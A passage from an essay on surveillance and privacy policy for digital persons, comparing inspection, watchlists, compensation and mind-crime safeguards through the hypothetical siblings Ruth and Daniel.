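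But 3,200 plotters wouldn't be on the list, and the 60 per cent figure is invented. If the agency did no better than chance, the list would contain about eight plotters. Bostrom offers no evidence on how well anyone could compile such a list, and says that whether barring people from materials would be enough depends on the details of the scenario.

The policy could also restore the original inequality. An official might argue that all digital persons think fast and can copy themselves, and put every one of them on the list. The law could prevent this by requiring a reason specific to the person, such as a threat she has made or a job she has applied for. It could also give her a hearing and remove her name after a fixed time. A hearing would alert a real plotter that the agency suspects him, but so would having to wear a tag around his neck.

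Denying materials is gentler, and in Ruth's case easier, because a laboratory can block her connection to its robots. For Daniel, every seller of the material has to know not to sell to him. If both are innocent, the mistake causes them some inconvenience, but nobody has seen their thoughts.

### Paying Ruth while the inequality lasts

If digital minds were more dangerous for a few years, a government might decide to go on inspecting Ruth and leave Daniel alone. It could at least set an end date, let an independent body review the need for inspection, and pay her. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving copies of early AI systems so that society can restrict them now and more easily compensate them after the danger has passed. They have in mind the forerunners of very powerful AIs, not uploaded humans like Ruth.

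The law's end date has to take her speed into account. If she runs a thousand times faster than Daniel, a law that expires after two years will last two thousand years for her. If it expired after two years of *her* time, it would end in less than 18 hours of Daniel's time, too soon for any parliament to review it. One solution would be to limit how much of each digital person's subjective time inspectors may examine without a warrant.

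Ruth could also ask the data centre to save her state and pause her until inspections ended, then resume her life with her privacy intact, though Daniel might have grown old by then. A government should probably offer this option, but it shouldn't treat her refusal to be paused as consent to inspection.

A rough estimate suggests that a government could afford to compensate digital persons for their lost privacy. The earlier calculation assumed that people would accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death to keep their thoughts private for life. If a government values preventing one death at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, that privacy is worth $10,000 per person. Paying 10 million digital persons would cost $100 billion once, less than a tenth of what Bostrom's freedom tags would cost every year. The true figure could be many times higher, especially for people who will live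 through centuries of inspection.

Temporary measures often outlast their original deadlines. Section 215 of the US Patriot Act, which the government later used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it until it lapsed in 2020. The government could easily keep extending Ruth's inspections too, because her inspectors would also be the main source of evidence about whether she was still dangerous. Payments that rose each year would give the government a reason to stop. Even then, this policy protects nobody from Daniel, and it leaves the siblings unequal for as long as it lasts.

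### Crimes inside a mind

Mind crime is the hardest case for anyone who wants to leave Ruth's thoughts alone. Suppose an upgrade lets her create conscious beings in her imagination, and she torments them. Her messages are friendly and she orders nothing dangerous, so the police have no grounds for a warrant. The victims can't call for help. Compulsory brain monitoring wouldn't solve this, because it would add surveillance of Daniel, who can't commit this crime.

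Officials could start by checking Ruth's electricity meter. Bostrom and Shulman claim that significant degrees of consciousness require significant computation. If they are right, a machine with only enough power to run Ruth has little computing power left to run anyone else. If it had 1 per cent to spare, a victim who needed as much computation as Ruth could live through less than four days for each year of her life.

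Four days of torture would still be terrible, and simpler victims, with minds more like a dog's, would take less computing power to run. But with a limit on spare capacity, most digital persons couldn't do much harm of this kind, so they wouldn't need to be inspected. The limit should also make encryption less useful to offenders. If computing on encrypted data keeps needing as much extra computing power as it does now, anyone who hid a mind that way would use a suspicious amount.

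Some internal inspection seems unavoidable for minds with plenty of spare capacity, and the forgetful inspector is the least intrusive way to do it. It would have to determine whether the mind contains another conscious being who is suffering, and nobody yet has an agreed test for that. For example, it would have to distinguish a digital actor who only portrays grief from one whose internal model of the character actually grieves. If it judged wrongly, it could interrupt a novelist's harmless work or leave a victim without help.

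If the inspector runs a copy of Ruth's mind, it also copies any victims inside and makes them suffer again, so it should examine a stored state without running it wherever it can. If it finds victims, erasing Ruth's machine would kill them. The authorities could instead pause the machine and keep its full state until a court had worked out how to separate the victims from Ruth.

### The siblings under each policy

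The table applies the five alternatives and the strong version of compulsory monitoring to Ruth and Daniel:

| Policy | Equality | Protection | Privacy lost | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search standard | High, if it limits what a search reveals | Stops plots that leave evidence | Little, except for suspects | High |
| Watching actions and materials | High | Good when an attack needs rare materials; none against the heater or mind crime | Some for both, but not their thoughts | Fairly high; parts exist |
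| Forgetful inspector for Ruth | Partial; only she is searched | Potentially high for crimes by or against digital persons; none against Daniel | Little if it works, everything if someone subverts it | Unknown |
| Watching people of heightened concern | High if both face the same criteria | Depends on the list | A lot for those listed, none for others | Moderate |
| Temporary, paid inspection of Ruth | Low until it ends | The same as inspecting her now; none against Daniel | All of hers for a time, none of his | Easy to start, hard to end |
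| Compulsory brain monitoring | Equal duties, unequal exposure | Almost none with today's decoders; could stop a planned heater attack with far better ones | As much of everyone's as devices can read | Very low |

The ratings for compulsory monitoring have the most evidence, because researchers have measured how badly wearable devices decode thoughts, but the rating for what monitoring could do with better devices is a guess. Experience supports the feasibility of warrants and of vetting laboratory staff, but not any particular estimate of how many catastrophes they would prevent. The ratings for the forgetful inspector are all judgement, since nobody has built one or a Ruth for it to inspect. The rating for the protection a watchlist would give is also judgement. The equality ratings rest on moral argument, so someone who thinks being searched is an insult even when nothing leaks would rate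 the inspector lower.

A government could combine several rows by adopting the common search standard and material controls for everyone, sending the forgetful inspector only to minds with room for victims, and compensating the people it inspects. Ruth would then get most of the privacy Daniel has, and he would keep his. For nearly every danger considered so far, this combination would protect people at least as well as today's headsets could, while burdening them much less.

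It would not stop Daniel if he sat alone at home planning to turn the dial. Brain monitors far better than today's might stop him. Until they exist, a government that feared the heaters would do more good by paying engineers to find a way to disable the heaters.
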